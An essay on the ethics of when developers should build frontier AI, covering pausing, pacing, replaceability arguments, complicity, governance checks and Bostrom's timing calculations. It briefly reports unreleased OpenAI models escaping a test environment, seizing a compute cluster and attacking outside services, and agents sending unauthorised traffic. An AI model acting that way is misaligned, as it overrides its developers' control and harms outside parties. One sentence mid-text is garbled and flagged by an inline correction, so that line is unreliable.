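# When to build powerful AI: developers' responsibility for timing in a divided society and a time of rivalry between states

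## The question of timing and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, do most of that work, and each must repeatedly decide how soon to build the next system. American developers now make that decision in a country divided over AI as well as older issues, and under a government that treats AI as a contest with China. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* illustrates how far apart people were in autumn 2026. President Donald Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", while David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wanted an immediate and indefinite international halt to frontier development.

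The moral question is whether a developer that could build the next system now ought to wait for better conditions. This is narrower than the question of whether anyone should build such systems at all. A developer that waits two years may build much the same system, but society will have changed, and relations between governments may be better or worse. Social division here means deep disagreement within a society about values, who should hold power, or AI.

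People use "slowing down" for quite different acts. A pause is a temporary stop by one or more developers to some or all frontier training or use. A moratorium, which Krueger was asking for, is a halt that binds several developers or states by agreement or law. Pacing lets capabilities keep growing, but at a rate that safeguards and institutions can match. In a release delay, the developer withholds a finished model from the public but carries on with the next one.

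### Four decisions that set the pace

A company makes at least four separate decisions that affect the pace of AI, and it can show restraint in one without changing the others.

A developer decides when to start training. Modern training begins with pre-training, a long and expensive run in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Until that run happens, there is no new system to steal, misuse or misjudge, so a delay at this stage postpones more of these risks than a delay at any later stage.

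A developer also decides how much of the research to let AI do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, divides this research into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and "research taste" (choosing the experiments worth trying). The more of this work models do, the sooner the next model arrives, and that model can do even more of it. This loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. Limiting it slows the growth in capabilities without ruling out any particular system.

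A company also decides when its staff and automated agents may start using a new model internally. This date gets less attention than the release date, although a model can cause harm before it is released. IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

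Release is the decision outsiders can see, but probably the one from which they can learn least about the speed of development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in early November, while employees were working with its most capable internal model. Holding a model back in this way does not slow the frontier, and it widens the gap between the models the company can use and those available to everyone else. IFP counts that gap among the serious risks because it could concentrate economic and other power in one firm, though it calls the risk speculative.

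A single company can act on all four. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that by 30 November 2026 Anthropic had put some restraint on each, including a 14-day wait before any new advanced model may help build its successors.

### Three grounds for delay

Why might a developer hold back at any of these points? People give three reasons, often in one breath.

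The most common reason to delay building powerful AI is that the system is not yet safe, because it might act against its makers' intentions or help someone do great harm. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains this reasoning in an essay from his series on the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to have the aims their makers intend). He argues that safety work takes time, and that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity, they will fail and humanity will be destroyed. This reason for delay no longer applies once there is good evidence that the developer can control the system.

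A second ground is that the public has not consented. Even a system that did exactly what its operators wanted could remake work, schooling and policing for people who never had a say. Giving them a say would require a legitimate decision, not more testing, though people also disagree about whose decision counts and how large a majority it needs.

The third is that states are too hostile for anyone to use powerful AI well. Two governments that expect the worst of each other may well turn a powerful system against each other before they put it to any better use. Good engineering doesn't solve this problem, because a system that obeys more reliably is also more useful to a government with an enemy.

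One of these grounds for delay can apply when another doesn't. A legislature could approve, by a wide margin, a system that nobody knows how to control. Two friendly governments could jointly build a system that most of their citizens reject. The grounds also differ in what a developer can do with the time it gains. It can spend six months on safety research, but it can't use that time to make peace between the United States and China or talk its fellow citizens into agreement. The value of a delay on grounds of consent or hostility therefore depends largely on what other people do in the meantime.

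Most calls to slow down rest on safety. Carlsmith writes almost entirely about loss of control. He guesses that other risks strengthen the case for restraint, but where the risk is concentrated power, he finds it far from obvious whether some kinds of restraint would help or hurt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, also argues mainly from safety and adds that society must have a say. The other two grounds, public consent and hostility between states, tend to appear as asides. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) doubted whether social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power AI will bring, which comes close to the worry about hostile states. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him in November saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic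 processes". But that dispute was about machines making decisions for people, and it did not settle whether people have agreed to anyone building the machines. Whether to wait for a less divided society or a calmer world depends on consent and hostility, and advocates of a slowdown have argued for those grounds much less carefully than for safety.

### The debate since 2022

Grace wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly tried to build a safe system first and had hardly considered asking anyone to slow down. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the leading developers did not pause. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an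 international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei made his call for pacing in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against an industry-wide slowdown.

In 2023 the signatories wanted an immediate pause of fixed length, whereas the employees in 2026 wanted the means to slow down if the evidence justified it. Carlsmith makes the same distinction when he writes of "building the brakes". A person can support having the means to slow down without believing that today's systems are too dangerous to continue.

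Grace's essay still makes the fullest case that people can influence when technology arrives. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or ethical concern. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists organised a moratorium on early recombinant DNA research. Countries barely pursue human cloning, though as far as she knows they never explicitly agreed not to. Progress can also stall for mundane reasons when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most of us suppose.

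The vaccine case shows that restraint is possible, but also that it can lead to a great many deaths. Few of the technologies in her examples were backed by some of the world's richest companies and a government pressing for the lead. She has no strong view on whether any particular measure is right, but she thinks the first guess about trying to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably". She also warns against treating any delay that can't last for ever as worthless, a habit that matters a good deal for questions of timing.

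### The Collingridge dilemma and differential development

Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter was that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, and he compares slowing down to study their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. In the extreme case, called lock-in, some values, rules or holders of power become very hard to change for a very long time. Amodei (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, without using Collingridge's name,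 that while AI's radical effects still lay ahead, even people with the will to act found it hard to design the right policies, and that Congress can take several years to pass a law.

Delay solves only part of a developer's problem. If people learn about AI systems mainly by building and using them, a developer that stops too early will learn little while it waits. Likewise, a company that withheld every system until citizens agreed to it would be asking them to judge something they had never seen. It would help to have more time between when a system's effects become visible and when its place in society is fixed. Recursive self-improvement could shorten that time, because the next system would arrive before anyone had understood the last one. More careful versions of pacing are meant to lengthen it.

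Differential development instead aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up protective ones relative to dangerous ones. It need not lower the overall speed. Grace includes it among the ways to slow dangerous AI, with researchers and funders moving from projects that yield large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that yield understanding. IFP bases its definition of pacing on much the same idea. Somebody specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds. Once a company's research passes a threshold, incentives encourage the company to move computing power and talent from that research into spreading existing AI or into work on safety and society's resilience. IFP points out that capabilities might still improve much faster under such a scheme than they do today.

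According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs people more than computers, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. The figures are a rough measure of the balance at one company, but there is plenty of room to shift it toward safety.

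Deciding what counts as protective is harder. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is clearly protective if the concern is safety, but it may not be if the concern is hostility between states, because it also gives each government a more dependable weapon.

### Why timing is pressing in late 2026

AI now does a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic grades its own research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas Anthropic measured. The company concedes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI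 models, provided an outside check in November after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

The direction of that finding looks fairly solid to me-free eyes of outside readers only in part, because its size is very uncertain.

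[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The section continues from here.]

The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR allows for anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and treats the staff's own estimates, which ran as high as twelvefold, as very weak evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to IFP, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, had seen no recent speed-up as of August. This may be partly because outsiders can test only what companies release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration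 is clear only when the count includes unreleased models.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable for anyone who wants a slower race, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration then under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed.

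## Whether a developer answers for building what others would build anyway

Developers who think AI is moving too fast, yet go on building it, often say that somebody else would build the same thing if they stopped. The replaceability argument is the claim that this makes the building permissible. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If this company doesn't build the next system, another developer will build much the same system at much the same time.
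2. An act is wrong only if it leaves the world worse than it would otherwise have been.
3. So this company does nothing wrong by building the system.

In a stronger version of the argument, a careful developer would do harm by stopping, because careless companies or authoritarian states would then lead and the system would be more dangerous in their hands. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable, and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief.

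A company can't easily defend the same decision by saying both that it is replaceable, so little depends on what it does, and that careless rivals would take its place, so a great deal does. If it makes the second claim, it has to answer for all its effects, including any effect on the speed of development. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, though it also has more influence in moving others towards better practice.

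Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, passes on the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. A developer who says yes is building only because others are, while one who says no would want to build even without rivals. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would answer, and presumes he would say no.

### Small differences and lost months

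The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could say the same. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from them, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if you judge acts by their results, as he does.

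Glover separates acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. A vote usually makes no difference to who wins, because an election has a sharp threshold and one vote rarely falls on it. But running an electric heater during a power shortage may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, a real effect that nobody notices. To show that such effects count, he imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. Every villager still goes hungry, though no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

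The pace of AI is more like the blackout than the election. One company's work seldom decides whether powerful AI ever exists, but each method it publishes and each product that draws in new investment may bring the next system a little sooner. If a company's work brings a system forward by four months, the company can be answerable for those four months even if someone else would have built the system anyway. Whether it did good or harm depends on what people would have done with the time. For example, if a way to control the system is ready two months too late, it would have been ready two months early had the company not sped things up.

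Glover's best reply to "someone else will" is that the choice has other effects. The scientist could do useful research instead. Taking the job makes weapons work a little more respectable among his colleagues, while refusing on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science. Such effects can reinforce themselves in what Glover calls spirals, as in a run on a currency, where each person who sells gives the next a reason to sell. He admits that the side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. It would be different for someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal people would notice, and the head of a frontier company is much closer to Russell's position. Amodei's call for pacing won Altman's public support, and someone with that much influence over rivals also influences them when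 his company speeds up.

None of this refutes the stronger version. Glover rejects the test "what if everyone did that?" because it can lead someone to ignore what others will actually do. A state in a balance of threats might apply the test, conclude that it should disarm, do so alone, and be destroyed. If a developer's withdrawal would give the lead to someone worse, Glover's reasoning implies that the developer should stay.

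### Harm that nobody does alone

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, disagreed with Glover about shares of responsibility. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) denied that each participant in a joint result is responsible for a fixed fraction of it. He thought we should ask instead what difference an act made compared with the alternatives, but also whether it was one of a set of acts that together do harm, since that too can make it wrong. In his best-known example, the Harmless Torturers, retold in the New Statesman, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current to a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, though no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

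Some invented numbers show how these views differ for AI. Suppose five companies together bring a dangerous system forward by 20 months. If any one of them had stayed out, the others would have done most of its work, and the system would have come only two months later. Dividing the acceleration equally makes each company responsible for four months. Counting only the difference each company makes gives it two months, which leaves ten of the 20 months attributed to no one. Parfit's appeal to the set accounts for all 20, because it holds that each company acts wrongly by belonging to the group that together brought the system forward by that much.

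He later withdrew that appeal. In *What We Together Do*, a rough unpublished draft, Parfit (1988) says that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to what we do together. He pictures choices as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. Some groups are in a flat valley, where nobody can get higher by moving alone. Two men are in such a valley if they shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Other groups are on a lower peak, where anyone who moves alone goes downhill, although all of them could reach a higher peak by moving together. Each person on the lower peak acts rightly, given what the others do, even though they act wrongly together. This need not mean that anyone deserves blame.

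Amodei's argument about authoritarian states amounts to a claim that developers are on a lower peak, and Parfit's later view gives them a good deal of comfort. But it doesn't let them assume the worst about each other, because what someone ought to do depends on what they have reason to believe the others will do. Parfit mentions a "credible joker" who misleads both parties into settling for less. Frontier developers can also talk to each other and to governments, which the people in his puzzles often can't do. A single company can try to arrange a joint move, and if it never tries, it hasn't done the best it could on its own.

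Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit's earlier view presupposed an easy, practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each one. This is hard to do for AI, because chip makers, academics who publish their methods and paying subscribers all speed up development a little, and it isn't obvious who belongs in the set. Counting only the difference each party makes avoids that question, but nobody knows how much later the next system would come if a given company dropped out. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up doesn't settle this, because it covers only one company's progress, and the whole field's could be quite different.

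### Taking part

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, makes responsibility depend much less on the difference someone makes. His *Complicitous Accountability* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the firestorm would have happened even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz holds each of them accountable because each joined in intentionally. What they owe varies with their position. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suggests regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, none of which we would expect of someone who was at home in Iowa at the time. We would think badly of an airman who didn't care about the deaths on the grounds that he had no effect on their number.

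Kutz's principle applies well within a company. The engineers who train a frontier model all intend to produce it, so none of them can excuse herself by saying it would exist without her. If a company of 5,000 people makes powerful AI arrive four months earlier, and this does harm, each employee who knowingly helped is accountable for all four months, not for a five-thousandth of them. The principle applies poorly between companies, because rival developers are each trying to win, whereas airmen on a raid share a mission. Rivals may all intend to take part in a race without intending to do anything together.

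Being accountable for the work also doesn't mean someone should leave. Glover is wary of what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the writer's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Someone who refuses on this ground avoids taking part in the wrong, but other people may suffer as a result. Glover thinks we can admire the character of a person who refuses and still believe they chose wrongly. An employee who stays to make a dangerous model safer could accept all this, provided that staying does make it safer.

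### Leading by example

Amodei calls his case for staying at the front the "Race to the Top". A careful developer publishes its safety methods, which other companies can adopt. Its good practices also attract talented people, so rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice decided their choice, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after a few recruits do so. He insists that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

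Mowshowitz replies that a company that races to lead by example induces others to race as well. They may copy its safety practices, but they also try to catch up with its models. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are, this is a poor trade. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can raise its rivals' standards from second place, though less powerfully. The answer then depends on how much extra influence a company gets from being first and how much its racing speeds up development, and nobody seems to have measured either.

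There is some evidence for the pull, but not much. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, although Mowshowitz says neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised. He finds the hiring story less convincing, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. The story is also Amodei's account of his own company. More seriously, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice in time if it can't. The stronger version of the argument works only if the developer is in fact careful, so it depends heavily on that promise to stop.

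Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is harsher. His *Full speed ahead!* responds to Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, not to the November proposals for slowing down. He accuses Amodei of seeing himself as a kind of superhero and suspects him of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. He also says nobody should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

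Häggström can only guess at Amodei's motive, and a bad motive wouldn't make the argument wrong. But every developer can tell itself that it is careful and its rivals are careless, and every developer has something to gain by believing it, though at most one of them can be the most careful. Häggström's point about consent is harder to answer. If others would build powerful AI without asking, that may be a reason to build it first, but it doesn't mean anyone has agreed to it.

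### Five honest developers and one mistake

Even well-meaning developers can go wrong as a group. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one way this can happen in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic party makes the decision, and that party is more likely than the others to have made a mistake.

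Suppose five developers each have a model that would do serious harm if released. They all test honestly, but each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging its model as safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. With ten developers it rises to 65%, although each is as careful as before.

The same numbers weaken the replaceability argument. If one developer has wrongly judged its model safe and is about to release it, the chance that at least one of the other four will make the same mistake is about 34%. So in roughly two cases out of three, no other developer would have made that mistake, and it is false that someone would have done it anyway.

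This assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If they all use the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, the chance of a release would fall back to 10%. Competition raises the chance, because a developer that sees a rival release may lower its own standard. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that a party in this position should give weight to what the others have concluded, for instance by talking to them or following the majority. A developer that finds itself alone in thinking a release safe should take the others' restraint as evidence that it has missed something.

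That rule doesn't always favour caution. If five parties could each veto a beneficial release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 41% of the time.

### The atomic scientists

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had a strong form of the argument about worse rivals, because many feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had misgivings about the weapon but thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and Rotblat left the project. It continued, with nearly all his colleagues still working on it.

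In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They wrote that they had worked so fast because they feared a German bomb. They warned that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited ground. They also suggested that the government might keep the bomb secret for a while, so that other countries would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that such a bomb worked. The government's scientific advisers saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August.

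Rotblat's reason for building the bomb was conditional, and he left the project when the condition no longer held. AI developers who cite authoritarian rivals have a similarly conditional reason, and they could say in advance how far behind those rivals would have to be before it no longer applied. Amodei's stated condition for stopping is whether AI can be built safely, not how close the rivals are. Franck's point about secrecy also applies to AI, since an impressive release shows every other developer what is possible.

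Rotblat's departure probably didn't delay the bomb. But he spent the following decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, so the effects Glover would have told him to look for came much later and were of a different kind.

The comparison fails in other ways. The bomb was a weapon, while most of what AI companies sell is useful to civilians. Germany turned out to have no serious bomb programme, whereas Chinese companies are openly releasing capable models. AI models now help to design their successors, which bombs didn't do. The physicists worked in secret for a government at war. The New York Academy of Sciences' *Scientists and War* quotes the historian Daniel Kevles on the troublesome question of whether scientists owe the state the use of their expertise for destructive purposes. The heads of AI companies aren't under government orders and choose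 their own dates for training and release, so they have more to answer for than the physicists did.

### Founders, staff, investors and governments

Founders and executives carry the most responsibility for pace because they set the dates and claim to influence the rest of the industry. They also know things outsiders don't, including how sure their researchers are that a model is safe.

Employees have less control, but an experienced researcher is hard to replace quickly, and others notice when one leaves. Two Anthropic employees made opposite choices in September. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on stress-testing the company's alignment methods, stayed. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic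 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. For Kutz, both took part in what the company had built by then. Glover would ask what each could achieve in his current position, and the answers could well differ.

The legal philosopher John Gardner argues that accomplices make a difference through what the main wrongdoers do. On that view, an investor that builds nothing itself still answers for the wrongs its money lets a company commit. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments on that scale make a later slowdown expensive, so whoever finances them has some influence over the pace of development for years afterwards.

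A government, unlike a company, can bind every developer in its territory at once. A company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors, but a law that makes them all wait removes much of that risk, at least at home. A government that presses its companies to hurry is responsible for making the replaceability argument truer.

These responsibilities don't add up to a fixed total. An investor's part in a decision takes nothing away from the chief executive's.

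Companies employ people whose job is to raise objections. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examines what happens to them under competition. He compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft on whether ethics staff could influence decisions, whether they could escalate a concern, and what happened when they did. All four companies had principles and review bodies, but he finds that these had less authority than their visibility suggested, and that the pressure to deploy left less time for review. His evidence includes Google's parting with the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI.

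The mechanism is plausible, but the study can't show that competition caused the conflict. Frimpong worked alone from public documents and interviewed nobody. He picked companies that had had public disputes and were under heavy competitive pressure, and he included no calmer company for comparison. He was therefore likely to find pressure and conflict together. He concedes that conflict was "less visible" at Microsoft, yet counts the company as part of the pattern. He did not study Anthropic.

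Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the same weakness and put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer needs a named person, a date and a number. It also needs an example of someone using or testing a power to stop, or an admission that nobody has.

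They propose a measure for each question:

- A named person owns every consequential decision, and a record made beforehand shows who objected and what they said. Each AI agent also has a named owner and an expiry date.
- A supervisor works inside the company with independent funding and can halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit can look and publish, but they can't stop anything.
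- The company publishes how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for what must be finished before the next step.

The record would make it harder for developers to excuse a decision by saying that others would build the same thing anyway, because a named person would have to explain the decision as their own rather than attribute it to "the industry". The published times would show whether checking was falling behind. Engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but it took an audit in July to establish what the traffic meant.

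A laboratory could publish all this alone, without slowing down or revealing much that helps competitors. Investors could refuse to hold companies that don't answer, governments could put the questions into their contracts, and hospitals and banks could ask them before buying. But the case for the measures rests on an analogy with fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervision, and none of these has had to cope with a system that can read the check and plan around it. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The four also leave the hardest part, a binding stop, for later. It would hold back only the first company to accept it, so they want it to take effect once a set number of laboratories have signed, and they expect that binding those unwilling to sign will take a law.

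## What a delay costs and what it can gain

If a company is responsible for bringing powerful AI forward by four months, someone has to work out whether those months did good or harm. During a delay, people die of diseases that a much more capable AI might cure, but researchers also have more time to make a catastrophe less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom tries to weigh these effects against each other. His earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, and Häggström calls the paper a bit of a shock because most of its calculations favour a fairly early launch.

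Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. In practice he counts people alive today. He thinks AI development is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A healthy person has no reason to play roulette, while a patient with severe heart disease may live longer by accepting a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone else alive now will die within some decades unless medicine improves greatly.

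### The go/no-go rule

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone, L1 the average number of years people could expect to live after a success, and L0 the number they can expect without superintelligence. A launch then gives people (1 − p) × L1 years on average, because a catastrophe leaves them none. It lengthens the average life when

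(1 − p) × L1 > L0, which is the same as p < 1 − L0/L1.

He sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). To estimate L1, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. So a launch would shorten the average life only if p were above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

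This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, p would have to stay below a third. The rule also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If one person in a hundred got it and the rest lived their usual 40 years, the average after a success would be 53.6 years, and p would have to stay below about 25%. Even below that threshold, 99 people in every hundred would be risking death without gaining any extra years. Bostrom sets aside the question of who benefits most, but a developer in an unequal society can hardly do the same.

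### How long to wait

A developer can also launch later, after safety work has reduced the risk. Bostrom assumes that each person has a constant 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch, and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining launch risk each year. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the best wait under his formula is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is a little over nine years. The best wait is longest when safety work is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast work soon removes most of the risk and very slow work gives little reason to wait.

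Bostrom then adjusts how much the extra years are worth. Many people care less about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as this one. A 1,400-year life is then worth only about 33 present years, against 18 for an ordinary one, so there is less reason to gamble on it. If life after a success were also twice as good, people would lose more by waiting. Finally, people may value their thousandth year less than their fortieth. Few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining lifespan and immediate death. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics research, and it makes him somewhat more cautious.

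The waits below assume that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The highest acceptable risks and the waits in the first row follow from Bostrom's formulas, and the other waits come from the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Assumption added | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
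|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A modest discount rate cuts the 97% figure by more than half, which suggests that anyone quoting it should also state its assumptions. The best launch date is also unsafe. On the assumptions in the first row, it comes when the risk that launching would kill everyone has fallen to about 19%.

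Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as many theories of social welfare do. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble, and the old and ill can't wait long for better odds, so the extra weight favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that their people still have fewer years left on average. He rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at seventy, which would favour waiting because the young would have much to lose and the old little to gain. He does so partly because of a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

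The argument based on the interests of the worse off works only if they get the treatments. If rich countries kept the treatments to themselves for fifty years, the poor would bear the same risk of extinction as everyone else, and many would die before they gained anything.

### What a year of waiting has to buy

A company deciding whether to wait one more year needs a simpler rule. The following one is a simplification, and Bostrom doesn't give it in this form.

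Let d be the share of people who die in a year, and suppose that a year's safety work lowers the risk from p to p − x. Launching now is worth (1 − p) × L1 to the average person. Launching in a year is worth (1 − d) × (1 − p + x) × L1, because only a share 1 − d of people will still be alive to benefit. (This ignores the year of ordinary life that people get while they wait, which is tiny next to 1,400.) Waiting is better when

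Suppose a delay loses a fraction d of the value of a good outcome but lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to p − x. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the delay raises expected value when (1 − d) × (1 − p + x) > 1 − p. Since d is small, this means roughly x > d × (1 − p).

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk, p, is 20%, another year of delay is worthwhile when it cuts that risk by more than 0.6 percentage points (0.75% × 0.8). This threshold no longer includes L1, so it matters little whether people would live for 1,400 years or 14,000.

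Bostrom's own model justifies much less delay. With the same 20% risk, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 1.9 points to be worthwhile, because he puts the yearly death rate at 2.5%. He spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas today's population is fairly young and most of its deaths are decades away. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it more than triples the deaths expected during a short delay. Safety work that removes a tenth of a 20% risk in a year cuts it by two points. That is barely enough at his death rate, but more than three times what the actual rate requires. The best delay in that case would be several years at the actual rate, rather than eight months at his.

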